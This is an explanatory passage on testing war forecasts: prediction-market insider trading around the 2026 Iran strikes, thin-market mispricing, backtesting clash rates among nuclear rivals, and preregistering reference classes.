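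Some of the bettors probably knew about the military action in advance. The analytics firm Bubblemaps identified nine linked accounts that won 98% of more than 80 bets, mostly on American military action against Iran. According to IBTimes UK's *Insider Trading?*, the accounts appeared only days before the first strikes in late February, though Bubblemaps' chief executive said there was no conclusive evidence linking the traders to the United States. US prosecutors charged a soldier, who pleaded not guilty, with using secret information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's leader. Israel has indicted a civilian and an air force reservist over bets on the date of its June 2025 attack on Iran. *Why did Polymarket trading surge an hour before the Iran war started?* (Overton, 2026) examines suspicious trades just before the American and Israeli strikes that began the 2026 war with Iran.

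Insiders can make a prediction market's prices more accurate, but usually only shortly before the event. A trade made an hour before a bombing doesn't help a forecaster who needs a probability for next year. Tests of a market's accuracy should therefore use prices from a fixed time before the outcome, such as three months, because final prices can reflect leaked information rather than forecasting skill.

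The New Republic's *Trump’s War Sparks Tsunami of Insider Trading* reports on a study of long shots, defined as bets of more than $2,500 with less than a 35% chance of winning. Long shots on military and defence actions won 52% of the time. That is strong evidence that some traders had inside information, but it doesn't mean that military events priced below 35% happen 52% of the time, because the study counted large bets, not events. One surprise strike that attracted 19 such bets counted 19 times.

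Thin trading is a bigger problem for small, distant risks. Suppose a contract on a US–China clash by 2030 costs 5 cents, and a trader is sure the true chance is 2%. To profit, the trader pays 95 cents for the opposite contract and waits four years for a dollar. That returns at most 1.3% a year, so the trader would do better with a savings account unless the platform pays interest. The price can stay too high because nobody has a good reason to correct it. For nuclear war, the price may instead be too low, because someone who bets on it and wins is unlikely to collect.

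A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. A government or an activist could buy enough contracts to make a war look imminent, and journalists might report the price as news. A trader with influence over a military operation could profit by changing its date.

Financial markets provide a longer record. In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, Chadefaux (2017) used government bond yields from 1816 to 2007 to estimate how likely investors thought wars were, and found that they tended to underestimate the risk. Having money at stake evidently didn't make them calibrated. But bond investors were also betting on inflation and default, so the result may not apply to contracts on a specific attack.

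### Scoring more common events

A forecaster can test the same skills on events that happen more often than war. Each month, they could forecast whether two rivals will exchange fire, whether one will announce a mobilisation, or whether the number of Chinese ships around Taiwan will exceed a set level. If such events have about a 20% chance, the forecaster can tell 20% from 50% with 14 independent forecasts as reliably as they could tell 2% from 5% with 200. Twenty questions a month would give 240 forecasts in a year, though many would be about the same few disputes and so would not be independent.

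These questions test only the early steps of escalation. A forecaster could predict mobilisations very well and still be wrong about how often they lead to war. Skill doesn't always transfer between subjects, as Tetlock and colleagues found with proliferation and borders. Good calibration on events given a 20% chance also doesn't prove that a forecaster can tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance.

### Testing the procedure on past years

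Backtesting means applying today's procedure to an earlier date, using only what people knew then. As a small example, at the start of 2019 the five pairs of nuclear-armed rivals in the worked forecast had a combined 113 years of observation and one serious clash, at Kargil in 1999. The estimated rate was therefore 1.5 ÷ 113, or 1.3% a year for each pair. The pairs add a combined 40 years from 2019 to 2026, so the procedure would have predicted 0.53 clashes. There were two, in the Galwan Valley in 2020 and between India and Pakistan in 2025.

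Two or more clashes would happen about 10% of the time even if the predicted rate was right, so the two observed don't establish that the forecast failed. But the earlier count left out the airstrikes India and Pakistan exchanged in February 2019. Including them makes three clashes, and the chance of at least three at the predicted rate is only about 2%. Whether the procedure appears to have failed therefore depends on how the forecaster classifies one event, and someone who already knows the result isn't well placed to decide that.

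The forecast for the narrower class, without land borders, did better, with 0.17 clashes expected and none observed. But if the forecast rate was exactly right, there was an 84% chance of seeing no clashes, and a slightly wrong rate would have made that result almost as likely.

Hindsight is also hard to remove. Researchers revise old datasets, so the version a forecaster downloads today isn't the one people had in 2019. Even the choice of keywords for a model that forecasts from newspaper text might reflect knowledge of which crises became wars. The problem is worse for AI forecasters, because a language model may have been trained on text that describes the outcome. A fair test would use events that happened after the model's training data ended and block it from searching for news published after the forecast date.

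Comparing models is difficult too. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found that the systems varied considerably in their key parameters and that their developers needed to share more data and code. Predicting 25 deaths next month is much easier than predicting 1,000 deaths next year. Any test should also score new wars separately, since it is easy to predict that a country at war will still be at war.

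A backtest of forecasts of AI-enabled escalation mostly checks the base rate. Militaries used little AI in most of the years the backtest covers, so it can't show whether the AI multiplier is right.

### Recording the reference class first

The forecaster can publish the counting rule, the list of cases, the weights and the AI multiplier before calculating the answer. In the worked forecast, this would have settled in advance whether to exclude pairs with a land border, a choice that cut one estimate from 8.7% to 2.1%.

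Recording the probability of each step helps, as well as recording the final probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons by 2007. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. Their final forecasts would get identical scores, but by 2007 we would know that the first person was badly wrong about the regime and the second was too sceptical about the bomb.

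They also suggest that people who disagree design a test together and state beforehand how much each possible result would change their minds. For example, someone who expects AI to double the odds that an incident leads to fighting could agree with a sceptic on which incidents to count and for how long.

A published reference class can still be a poor one. A forecaster could also register ten classes and later highlight the one that did best, so readers need to see all ten.
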